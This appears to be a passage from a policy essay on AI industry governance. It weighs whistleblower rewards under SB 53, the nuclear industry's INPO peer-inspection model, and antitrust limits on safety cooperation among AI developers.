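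Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose false claims on the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the gap.

A later change in the law, in 2010, allowed a better test. It let the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with others that already faced similar state laws, and estimated that the change reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies. This suggests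 that the prospect of a report can deter misconduct even if nobody makes one.

The same method would be hard to apply to SB 53. A reward of 10% to 30% of a $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than some AI researchers would risk losing by reporting their employer. Fraud also leaves financial records that investigators can check, whereas a warning about an AI model may rest on a disagreement about what the model could do. Rewards would work best for reports of specific facts, such as a falsified test or an incident that a company hid from the state.

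### Why nuclear companies inspect one another

Competitors may sometimes understand a danger better than a regulator does. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American support for nuclear power fell to 46%, from 69% two years earlier, according to Live Science. One company's failure had damaged the whole industry, and that December its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

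The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants with teams that include staff from other companies, and rates each plant. It discusses the results privately with chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know how it was rated. The ratings also affect what owners pay their shared insurer. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) described these pressures in *Deep Water* and recommended that oil companies create a similar body.

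Peer pressure was sometimes too weak without government action. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's owner did not make the necessary changes. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left (Joseph Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994).

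American nuclear plants had fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO began work. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so the trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes plant operators more willing to be candid but prevents outsiders from judging its work.

AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible, since an attack by one company's AI agents can lead governments to restrict every developer. But most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a reactor. An AI developer that showed competitors its unreleased model could lose a valuable lead. Oil companies also risked losing an advantage by sharing information with competitors. Their industry placed its new safety centre within the American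 Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned against relying on that body.

### How competition law limits cooperation

American law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. A promise by the leading AI developers to delay their next models could fall under that rule, because customers would have fewer products to choose from. The agreement might be illegal even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful.

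Antitrust law gives developers more freedom to share information about a security flaw or agree on how to test for it. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Developers could reduce the legal risk further by having an independent body collect test results without passing on information about prices, customers or release dates.

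The hardest case is when a test shows that a model is dangerous and other developers want its owner to wait. If they threaten to cut the company off from shared data or computing power, they may be protecting the public, removing a competitor or both. A government agency could make the decision instead, so that rivals would not need to reach an agreement. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, provided that an agency approved each one and could end it. Without such a change, developers that cooperate take on some legal risk, which others can cite as a reason to refuse.
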